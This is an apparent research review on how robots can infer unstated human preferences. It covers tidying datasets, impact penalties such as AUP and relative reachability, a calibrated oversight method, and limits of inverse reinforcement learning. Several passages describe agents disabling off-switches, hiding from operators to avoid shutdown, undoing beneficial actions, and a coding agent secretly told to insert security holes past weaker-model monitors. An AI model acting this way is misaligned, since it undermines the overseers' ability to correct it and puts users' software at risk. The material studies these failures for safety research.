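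In one test, the program learned from 48 examples of a table set for two, and then added a missing object to new settings. On average it placed the object 4.4 cm from the correct position, compared with 7.9 cm for a method that copied the most similar example. In another test, it learned from rows of knives and forks sorted by type and size. It then placed spoons, which were not in its training examples, with an average error of 4.8 cm.

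These tests had a right answer because a computer had generated the layouts from known rules. They show that the method can recover a pattern from a few dozen images, but apart from a small demonstration with a mug, a book and a pen, the data contained nobody's actual preferences. Kapelyukh and Johns propose training on photographs of desks and dishwashers from the web, which would contain real preferences. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) moved further from human evidence in *Knolling Bot*, teaching a robot arm tidiness from 2.4 million layouts made by a program that packed objects into as little space as possible. The results look neat, but the training layouts don't reflect any person's reasons for putting an object in a particular place.

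Even with real photographs, the cost would measure how unusual a layout is. If the fork is on the left in 90% of photographs and on the right in 10%, a perfectly trained network gives the right-hand position an extra cost of ln 9, or about 2.2. The extra cost is the same whether the tables with the fork on the right were set by left-handed diners for themselves or by careless people who made a mistake.

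A more serious limitation for the vase is that SceneScore compares only layouts of the same objects, because a tidying robot may move things but not alter or discard them. Adding 1,000 to the cost of every layout that contains a broken vase would leave the loss unchanged, since the real layout and its counterexamples would all contain the same broken vase and the extra amount would cancel. The network therefore learns where people would put a broken vase, but not whether they would prefer an unbroken one.

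### When is an object out of place?

Two projects from 2022 tried to detect misplaced objects in whole rooms. In *TIDEE*, Sarch, Fang and colleagues (2022) built a simulated robot that explores a house, picks out objects that seem out of place and finds better places for them. To train its detector, they took furnished rooms from a simulator and treated the designers' original positions as correct. They then moved objects to random places and dropped or pushed them, and labelled these objects as out of place. The detector uses both the image and short sentences about each object's surroundings, such as a statement that the alarm clock is on the sofa.

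The detector scored 39 out of 100 for finding misplaced objects, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. A version that used only the sentences, but had perfect information about what each object was and where it stood, scored 85. Most of the difficulty in these rooms was therefore in seeing the objects correctly. Judging which ones were out of place was fairly easy, because an object thrown across a room tends to land somewhere odd. Sarch and colleagues acknowledge that random mess may not resemble the mess people make. A person who leaves a mug by the bed has a reason, and might be annoyed to find it gone in the morning.

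Five people also compared the robot's placements with alternatives. They preferred the robot's placements to the messy positions 92% of the time, but to the designers' original positions only 34% of the time. The robot's placements got only 54% of the votes against a simple rule that put each object wherever that type of object most often went.

A single instruction could override what the detector had learned. Alarm clocks often stood on desks in the training rooms, so the detector gave three clocks on desks only an 8% to 12% probability of being out of place. After a little more training with the sentence "alarm clock is supported by desk" labelled as out of place, the probabilities rose to between 62% and 76%. A desk was a reasonable guess when the owner's preference was unknown, but the owner's instruction had to take priority once it was given.

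*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) relied on 372 online workers instead of designers. It showed them an object and a room, and had them sort the room's surfaces and containers into three groups: where the object would be after tidying, where it might be before tidying, and where it would be unlikely to be found. Ten people judged each pair of object and room. A placement counted as correct if more than half put it in the first group, and as misplaced if more than half put it in the second.

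Agreement was fair to moderate for about 90% of the data, even after Kant and colleagues kept only the eight most consistent answers out of each ten. People agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment, and less about fruit, packaged food and medicines. Medicines show why agreement is a poor measure of how much a placement matters. One family may keep its pills in the bathroom and another in the kitchen, but both would be alarmed to find them on a toddler's bed.

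Workers put a surface in the "misplaced" group if they would expect to find the object there before somebody tidied up. That includes ordinary mess that many people live with happily, such as a cup on the couch, so "misplaced" does not mean "objectionable". If a robot put a laptop in the sink, most workers would probably call the location implausible, but the study did not ask them whether they would mind.

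### One household's taste

Later work has concentrated on individual differences. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) uses 432 arrangements of household objects made by 72 people recruited online. Each person arranged six sets of objects in pictures of one environment, which was a pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. The study included 93 kinds of object and 15 environments. A program was then given some of a person's earlier arrangements, and usually a partly filled version of a new one, and had to put the remaining objects where that person had put them.

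The best program matched the person's choice for 59% of the objects. It used a language model to turn the earlier arrangements into a list of preferences that allowed for several acceptable places. A program that copied its rules from just one earlier arrangement, without considering what was already on the shelves, reached 44%. One that considered only the current shelves reached 37%, but it lacked a large language model's general knowledge, so ignoring the earlier arrangements may not be the only reason for its lower score. The best program ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model might well do better.

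But it could not reach 100% by learning people's preferences, because people do not always arrange things the same way. Someone with two identical shelves may keep all her mugs together but not care which shelf they are on. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that their participants were less consistent than the invented users in earlier research, who followed fixed rules such as putting all produce on the middle shelf. Many of the 41% of placements counted as errors may therefore have been acceptable.

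To check this, they asked 108 other people to look at a participant's earlier arrangements and rank the results of four programs. The raters tolerated most variations but penalised irrelevant objects in places with a special purpose, such as a fridge's vegetable drawer, or within easy reach, such as the bottom shelf of a cabinet. This is the closest result here to a measured objection. But the raters were guessing what a stranger would prefer and ranking whole arrangements, so their answers don't show whether that stranger would have minded.

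In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied people's reasons for placing objects where they do. They had 63 participants arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, say how satisfied they were, and rate statements about how they had decided. The statements covered four considerations: whether an object suits the space, whether it is easy to reach in daily use, whether it belongs with the objects around it, and whether other people would expect to find it there.

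The arrangements had little in common. Fashae and colleagues measured the overlap between two people by dividing the number of placements they shared by the number of different placements they made between them. The average was 0.27, with 0.33 for the kitchen and 0.22 for the living room. For ten objects, an overlap of 0.27 means two people agree on about four. Two of the kitchen participants, for example, both put the cutlery in the drawers, the kettle on the countertop, the spices in the upper cupboards and the surface cleaner in a lower cabinet. They disagreed about the other six objects, including the apples, which one kept in the fridge and the other in a bowl, and the tea towel, which one hung on the oven and the other put in a cabinet.

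Three of the considerations predicted how satisfied people were with their arrangements, but the fourth, what others would expect, had no statistically reliable effect. Fashae and colleagues suggest that this kind of common sense, which covers safety, hygiene and social norms, rules out some places altogether, and that people then choose among the rest for other reasons. This would explain the weak result, because a rule that everybody follows cannot account for differences between people. Constraint inference relies on the same pattern when it treats a place people consistently avoid as forbidden.

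Their own planning program, though, added up scores for the four considerations, weighted by how much each participant said they mattered, instead of using common sense as a filter. A good score on one consideration could therefore make up for a bad score on another. For both of the living-room participants whose results they describe in detail, the program put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl. It matched between 40% and 90% of the placements made by each of the four people they chose as examples.

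*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that asks a person questions in a short conversation and writes down rules such as "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch". The system could not have learned this rule by looking at a cupboard, because the coffee stays in the same place all day. "Transferable" means that one language model can use rules another has learned, not that one person's rules suit somebody else.

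One of their tests used the Housekeep data. For each object, a language model chose among eight places, only one of which counted as correct. Without any information about the user, models averaged 28.0%. Ten examples of the user's choices, which a robot might gather by looking around the house, raised this to 38.1%, and CLIPR's questions raised it to 47.8%. However, the user was artificial. For each type of object, Hyk and Saisubramanian set the user's preference to the place that Housekeep's workers most often accepted, so it reflected popular choice rather than individual taste. Workers had also accepted up to four of the other places. A model that always picked an acceptable place at random could therefore have scored as little as 20% without doing anything people would mind.

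In another test, with 30 real people choosing among options in a kitchen, CLIPR chose what the person wanted in 84% of familiar situations and 87% of new ones. Nearly all the participants agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

### Shared norms, personal taste and habit

A typical arrangement may reflect a norm that most people share, the taste of one household, or mere habit. Each supports a different conclusion about who would object.

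Shared norms are the best evidence of what people would object to. If hundreds of unrelated households keep cleaning fluid away from food, even though the shelf next to the flour is often handier, they probably have a reason, and a robot can expect a new owner to share it. But a norm does not show how strongly people feel. Nearly everyone keeps cutlery in a drawer, but hardly anyone would be upset by a fork on the counter. Some norms also exist because people have never got round to changing things, as with the missing signs near cliffs.

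When an objection is a matter of taste, a robot can learn it only from the household that holds it. Data from a thousand other kitchens won't show whether Alice wants her apples in the fridge, and a robot trained on all of them would push her towards the average. The robot has to learn from her own kitchen, where it has far fewer examples. It also has to leave room for deliberate exceptions. If Alice props a broom across a doorway as a message, the broom is statistically out of place, and a tidying robot would put it back in the cupboard.

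Habit is the weakest evidence, and a robot can easily mistake it for taste. Suppose Alice's scissors are in the left-hand drawer in all twenty photographs of her kitchen. She may have chosen that drawer carefully, or she may have dropped them there the day she moved in and kept returning them. Both explanations fit the photographs equally well, so more photographs of the same kind would not help tell them apart. The difference would show if somebody moved the scissors to the right-hand drawer. If Alice had chosen the left one for a reason, she would probably move them back. If not, she might just get used to the new place. Even then, she might be irritated the first time she couldn't find them, so moving things kept somewhere out of habit is not always harmless.

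None of these studies measured objections directly. They recorded where people put things, which of several arrangements they preferred, how satisfied they were with their own, or whether a machine had guessed their choice correctly. Fashae and colleagues came close in one task, where participants rated a layout they were given and then rearranged it. But a low rating for a whole layout does not show which object was the problem, and people may move an object to a slightly better place without having minded where it was. A more direct experiment would be to show people pictures of their own kitchens with one thing changed at a time, and ask whether they would mind the change and how much trouble they would take to undo it.

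## The alternative of limiting all change instead of inferring wishes

A robot cannot tell from twenty photographs of Alice's kitchen whether she would mind if somebody moved her scissors. It could leave the scissors alone, along with everything else its task gives it no strong reason to touch. Researchers build this caution into an agent with an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's score for changes it makes to the world, whether or not anybody minds them.

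### Keeping options open for an unknown goal

The best argument for impact penalties starts from the fact that designers can correct their mistakes. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robot assistant in a factory whose designers gave it a faulty reward. They can fix the reward if the robot has only gone to the wrong place, but if it has wrecked an expensive machine, the fix comes too late. The machine could have made many kinds of product, so wrecking it interferes with many possible objectives, probably including the one the designers meant. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a wide range of objectives will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even without knowing which it is.

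An agent like this doesn't need to model how Alice makes choices or estimate how long she has lived in the house. It can protect a vase that she never came near, which RLSP failed to do when it knew where she had started. It should also err mostly by doing too little. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, called the approach "minimalistic value alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Specifying everything people want is hard, but a rule of thumb such as "have little impact" might still exclude the worst outcomes. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole Earth into them. Krakovna points out that the loss of the Earth would be a side effect.

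Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of such an objective. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s′* is a baseline state, and *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline. The weight *λ* sets how large the penalty for deviation is. (It is unrelated to the *λ* that weighted Alice's instruction in RLSP.) They prefer a penalty to an outright ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. For example, the reward for making an omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the small gain from a shortcut that breaks a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

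### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started work, and it works well as long as nothing else changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room on an unrelated errand. When the customer eats the sushi, the world deviates from its starting state, and the agent is penalized as if it had destroyed the dish itself. When deviation was measured by relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent knocked the sushi off the belt so that the customer could not eat it, a behaviour Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

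The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step until the episode ends. With some measures of deviation, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

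Turner and colleagues avoid both problems with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. This baseline needs an extra calculation to account for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the agent has to simulate what would happen after each choice if it then did nothing.

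Removing every incentive to offset also removes useful ones. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the future breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty. Closing the door is desirable offsetting because the robot opened it only as a means to go shopping. Putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt is undesirable because keeping the vase intact was the purpose of the rescue. To distinguish these cases, the robot has to know why somebody gave it the task.

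Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver stops steering, so at every moment the stepwise baseline contains a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot driver would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

The choice of baseline also involves assumptions about people. Turner and colleagues interpret the starting-state baseline as assuming that the world is already arranged to suit the correct objective, which is close to Shah's premise about lived-in rooms. They interpret the inaction baseline as assuming that processes already under way will arrange it that way, and the stepwise baseline as assuming that people and other processes keep rearranging it in response to what the agent does.

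### The measure of deviation

One simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so it gives a robot that has broken one vase no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. It also fails in the world with the box. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it and cannot restore the original scene exactly. The penalty is therefore the same whether the box is stuck in a corner or somewhere the agent can still move it.

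Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, considers every state instead of just one:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

*R*(*x*; *y*) is the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already in *y* and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise, it shrinks with each step needed to get there. If each step multiplies it by 0.99 and mending a vase takes 50 steps, the reachability of the mended vase is about 0.61. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states *S*. The agent pushes the box along the wall rather than into a corner because the corner would put more states out of reach.

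This measure increases with the size of the damage, but unevenly. In a hypothetical room with a hundred vases, where each is either whole or broken and none can be repaired, breaking the first vase makes half of all the states unreachable. Breaking the second makes another quarter unreachable, and the third another eighth. After seven breakages, more than 99% of the states are unreachable, and the robot's total penalty for smashing the remaining ninety-three vases would be less than 0.01.

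Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can simply be random numbers attached to states. For each one, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most that the agent could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

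AUP divides this sum by a scale, multiplies the result by *λ* and subtracts the product from the task reward. The scale is usually the total the agent could attain after doing nothing, which keeps the penalty comparable across different sets of auxiliary rewards.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues justify penalizing gains with the example of an agent that will be shut down if it does nothing. By hiding from its operators, the agent greatly increases its ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalizing gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome. Some recent work still penalizes only harm, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which also uses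 the stepwise baseline.

Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five gridworlds, each built to tempt the agent into one kind of bad behaviour.

| | Pushing a crate into a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Returning a rescued vase to the belt | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | avoids | avoids |
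| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | avoids | avoids | fails | fails | avoids |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | avoids | avoids | fails | avoids | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | avoids | avoids | avoids | fails | avoids |
| AUP, losses only | avoids | avoids | fails | avoids | avoids |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | avoids | avoids | avoids | avoids | avoids |

The theory predicts most of the failures, and Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains. More surprisingly, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to make the agent careful. This supports their claim that seemingly unrelated goals tend to depend on the same options.

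The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its tiny world, and a version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible in a real house. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) also objects that these measures require states the agent can observe, while advanced agents work in open-ended settings that they can never fully observe.

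### A vase, a flowerpot and one weight

Whether the robot breaks a vase can depend on *λ*, as in this invented example. Alice's robot has three auxiliary goals, one of which requires an intact vase. Breaking the vase cuts the attainable value of that goal from 0.9 to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the average change is 0.3. The shortcut over the vase saves a step worth 0.1. Leaving out the scale, the robot gains 0.1 − 0.3*λ* by breaking the vase. If *λ* is 0.2, the gain is +0.04 and the robot breaks the vase. If *λ* is 1, the gain is −0.2 and the robot walks around it. The robot's choice changes at *λ* = 1/3.

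The hall might also contain a cracked flowerpot that Alice has been meaning to throw away for months. Like breaking the vase, taking the pot to the bin would save the robot a step worth 0.1 and cut one attainable value from 0.9 to 0, because one of the goals happens to require the pot to be in the hall. The reward doesn't include Alice's wish to be rid of it. With a weight of 1, the robot leaves both objects alone, and with a weight of 0.2, it removes the pot but also breaks the vase. No weight gets both right, because the numbers are the same for both objects. If the pot were not in the robot's way, removing it would earn nothing, and any weight above zero would prevent it.

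Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for each kilogram of waste. Because the penalty depends only on mass, the controller may choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Weighting the penalty heavily makes the controller shut the plant down, while weighting it lightly risks a release of poison. The penalty would also discourage the controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

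In practice, designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take an agent from doing nothing to causing harm. In Alice's hall, lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.3 makes the robot remove both objects instead of leaving both in place.

The problem may get worse as agents improve. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny causes have large effects, so a robot that could predict the consequences of its actions in enough detail would find that crossing the room changes the weather months later. A strong penalty on every difference would then stop it from moving at all, while a weak one might not stop it from causing a hurricane. People care about the hurricane and not about a change from one mild day to another, but the hurricane isn't necessarily the larger physical change.

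### Shah's three desiderata

Shah would like an impact measure to prevent catastrophes, let the AI system do what people want, and stay neutral about human values. He thinks satisfying two of these goals is easy but doubts that any single penalty can satisfy all three. For example, if the maximum reward for a task is 1, a penalty of 2 for anything except inaction is neutral and very safe, but the agent never does anything. Lowering the penalty makes the agent useful but allows some dangerous plans. Shah worries that at intermediate settings the agent would be neither safe nor useful.

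His reason is that the size of a change doesn't determine how much people mind it. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though the program and its physical effects would have been the same as in reality. A penalty that doesn't depend on values would have to permit AlphaGo in both cases or forbid it in both.

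This argument seems right about a strictly neutral penalty, though Shah says he has not proved his general claim. Turner replied in an online discussion that researchers had wrongly given up on impact measures before, and that failing to see a solution is weak evidence that none exists. Krakovna largely agrees with Shah. In the AXRP interview, she said that a measure both neutral and useful is probably impossible, and recalled an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is harmless if the water is ordinary, but not if somebody needed that particular water. She thinks a separate penalty could still be useful, even if it includes information about human preferences, because people could inspect that part of the reward on its own.

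Inferring wishes does not satisfy all three desiderata either. Shah deliberately gives up neutrality in RLSP so that the robot can make changes people want, and he does not present the method as protection against catastrophe.

### If the true goal arrives later

Three years after AUP, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) gave a stronger defence of impact penalties in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They argue that an agent should keep its options open when it will learn its true goal later, and compare such an agent to a driver with no passenger yet who waits somewhere convenient for many likely pickups.

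In their model, the agent begins with a range of goals that it considers possible, each with a probability. At some later time a person reveals the true one, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as it can. Before that, it has no way to learn anything about the goal. They prove that the best behaviour while waiting is a trade-off between the reward the agent can expect now and its ability to achieve the possible goals later. If the chance of learning the goal is *p* at every step, the agent should act as though its reward were

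$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

The first term contains the average reward over all the possible goals. The second contains the average of *V*\*, the most reward the agent could get from state *s* if a given goal were the true one. The agent also discounts the future more steeply, because the waiting may end at any moment. The agent should mostly act on its best guess when *p* is small, but flexibility matters more as *p* grows.

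This gives the weight on lost ability a clearer meaning. When the formula is rewritten as a reward minus a penalty, the weight is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the robot's chance at each step of hearing what Alice really wants. A weight of 1 suits a robot with a chance of one in two, and a weight of 0.2 suits one with a chance of one in six. In 2019, Turner and colleagues could describe the weight only loosely, as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be.

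They tested AUP by this standard in two of the earlier gridworlds, using 1,000 random goals and revealing the true goal after ten steps. In the crate world, AUP scored higher than an agent with no penalty for 78% of the goals. In the world with the walking person, it did so for only 49%, and Turner and colleagues do not know why. AUP did far better when the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect, which is what they had designed it for. It lost very little even when the designer had been completely wrong and the true goal was the exact opposite, to cause the side effect and stay away from the target.

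But the theory does not fully justify AUP. In the formula, what would have happened if the agent had done nothing is a constant that the agent cannot affect, and gains in ability count in the agent's favour. The formula therefore does not imply the stepwise baseline or the penalty for gains, both of which AUP needed to pass all five tests in 2019. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these choices remain "more of an art than a science". They also warn that an agent rewarded for its own future ability might prevent people from correcting it.

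For unstated objections, the harder assumption to accept is that a person eventually reveals the complete and correct goal. Alice forgot to mention the vase in her first instruction to the robot, and she may well forget again in the second. If she does, the robot will preserve the vase only while it waits for that instruction. Once it believes it has heard the true goal, it will stop keeping its options open, pursue that goal alone, and break the vase.

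Also, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, the options in question are the agent's own. If a robot locked Alice out of her study and kept the key, she would lose the use of the room, but the penalty might be close to zero because the robot could still do nearly everything it could do before. A penalty could in principle measure Alice's options instead, but the robot would then need to know what she can do and which of her options matter to her.

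### Adjusting the weight as losses come in

Turner and colleagues fixed *λ* before the agent started work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts it continually according to how often things go wrong. Its method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers. An overseer can be anything that gives an action a numerical score, such as a small language model asked whether a piece of code looks suspicious.

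At each step the main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility *U*. One of them is a safe baseline action *a*₀, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to somebody else. The penalty Δ adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline, and CCO picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t\, \Delta(s,a), \qquad \Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

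After the action, CCO receives a loss *ℓ*, which is 0 if nothing went wrong and can be as high as 1. It then updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here *α* is the rate of losses the designer will accept and *η* is the size of the adjustment. With *α* at 5% and *η* at 0.3, a full loss raises the weight by 0.285 and a safe step lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe steps cancel one full loss, so the weight holds steady when one step in twenty is a full loss. If losses are more frequent, the weight keeps rising until the agent chooses the baseline action every time.

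Overman and Bayati prove a bound on the average loss over the first *n* steps:

$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

*λ*₀ is the initial weight, and *λ̄* is the weight at which the agent always falls back on the baseline. If *λ̄* were 3 and the weight began at zero, the settings above would guarantee an average loss of at most 8.7% over 300 steps, and this limit would approach 5% with more steps. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires that the baseline action never causes a loss, that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the baseline, and that CCO receives a report after each step on whether something went wrong. If the reports are noisy or delayed, a weaker bound still holds.

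The main experiment used 300 real software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard test for coding agents. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal patch, which served as the baseline, plus a medium one and a thorough one. About half the time, the agent writing the thorough patch had secret instructions to add a security hole. The overseers were ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call included the patch and four random files from the project, but no information about what kind of hole to expect.

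| Acceptable rate of sabotaged patches | Sabotaged patches chosen | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of sabotage stayed near or below the target, as the theory predicts, but the benefit was modest. At the 5% setting, CCO fixed about seven more bugs than the minimal patches did and let through fifteen sabotaged patches. Choosing the thorough patch at random one time in eleven, and the minimal patch otherwise, would also have kept sabotage at about 5% and would have fixed about 13.5% of the bugs. The overseers' scores therefore added less than one percentage point to the share of bugs fixed. Unlike random choice, CCO doesn't require knowing the rate of sabotage in advance. When Overman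 and Bayati raised the share of sabotage instructions from 20% to 80% partway through a run, CCO stayed within about two points of its target.

CCO looked more useful in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled unethical choices. In one game, an agent without a penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was essentially unchanged at 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped to 39.5.

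Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method that controls a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. In a house, a 1% rate might be acceptable for misplaced cups but not for fires. CCO also learns only from reported losses, so if Alice never notices a scratched table, the weight goes down.

### Whether neutrality is an advantage or a defect

CCO is largely no longer neutral, because somebody has to decide what counts as a loss. In the adventure games, the labels for unethical conduct determined both the losses and the baseline action. Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning those weights from human feedback. In Alice's hall, a heavy weight on the vase and none on the flowerpot would solve the problem, but choosing those weights requires learning what she would object to.

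Defenders of neutral penalties can reply that learning brings its own errors, such as RLSP's inference that Alice disliked having batteries. A penalty that doesn't rely on inferences about Alice's wishes cannot produce this error, and it would discourage throwing her batteries away for the same reason it discourages breaking the vase. Neutrality is an advantage when the possible damage is broad and permanent, because such damage, like a kitchen fire, interferes with almost any goal a person might have.

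Neutrality is a defect when the objection is particular to Alice or when she would welcome the change. A neutral penalty treats her grandmother's vase the same as an identical one she dislikes. The penalty also makes the agent less useful, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes as a general effect of limiting an agent's capabilities. That paper suggests one possible way to reduce risk without losing as much value, which is to learn people's preferences while the agent is working.

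Lindner and colleagues propose a compromise in which the robot asks a person about any action with a high penalty instead of ruling it out. The robot would ask Alice about both the vase and the flowerpot, and she would give different answers. But she would have to answer many such questions, and passive observation was supposed to remove that burden. Inferring her wishes spares her the questions but carries some risk that the robot will misread her, and that risk is worth taking only if watching her can show what she wants.

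## The case that observation alone cannot reveal what people want

However long a robot watched Alice, more than one reward function would still fit what it saw. Ng and Russell recognised this problem in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which describes every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. One of these gives every state the same reward, which makes any behaviour optimal, including twenty years of walking around a vase. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers often use this constant reward to illustrate the problem.

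A Boltzmann-rational Alice reveals more, because she would step on the vase fairly often if she didn't care about it. But her choices show only how much better one option is than another, not what either is worth. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the number of unknowns with the amount of evidence. In a world with *S* states and *A* actions, a policy consists of *S*(*A* − 1) independent numbers. An observer who has to infer Alice's patience, her reward and her beliefs about the dynamics has 1 + *S*(*A* − 1) + *S*²*A* unknowns. With ten states and five actions, that is 541 unknowns and 40 numbers to infer them from. Observing Alice for longer makes the estimates of those 40 numbers more precise but doesn't provide any new ones.

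Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that an observer can resolve much of the ambiguity about what a person wants by watching that person act in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience. Their result assumes that the observer knows how the person turns wishes into actions. Without that knowledge, the ambiguity is much worse.

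### Wishes and the way people pursue them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. One part is a reward function *R*, and the other is a planner *p*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair fits the observed policy *π* if

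$$p(R) = \pi$$

They suppose that the robot already knows Alice's policy *π* perfectly, so it can predict what she would do in every state and has nothing more to learn by watching her. They then prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One planner that does this for *π* ignores the reward function and always produces *π*, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

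The intact vase shows why this matters. Here are four versions of Alice who behave identically.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses her actions | What a robot should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vases | Competently | Protect the vase |
| Broken vases | Perversely, always picking the worst option | Smash the vase |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| To take exactly the steps she takes | One step at a time, with no thought for later | Help her take those steps |

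The perverse Alice wants the vase broken, but she fails every day because she does whatever a competent person with the opposite wishes would do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, her planner is −*p* and her reward is −*R*, and the minus signs cancel to give the same behavior as *p* with *R*.

A robot that gave all these possibilities equal standing could not find a safe compromise. Suppose the right outcome for the vase is worth 1 to Alice and the wrong one −1. If the robot protects the vase and she is perverse, it falls 2 points short of the best it could have done. If it smashes the vase and she is competent, it falls short by the same amount. Tossing a coin limits the expected shortfall to 1 in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible shortfall.

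### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity does not rule out the perverse Alice, even though she looks needlessly complicated.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Alice's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The Alice who acts from habit is very close to this minimum, because her program is the behaviour plus a short statement that she wants nothing. The perverse Alice needs only two more minus signs than the competent one.

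Suppose the shortest program for Alice's behaviour is a million bits long. Adding the claim that she wants nothing takes 100 more bits, while adding an account that separates her real wishes from her mistakes takes 5,000. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so it would make the first explanation 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the second.

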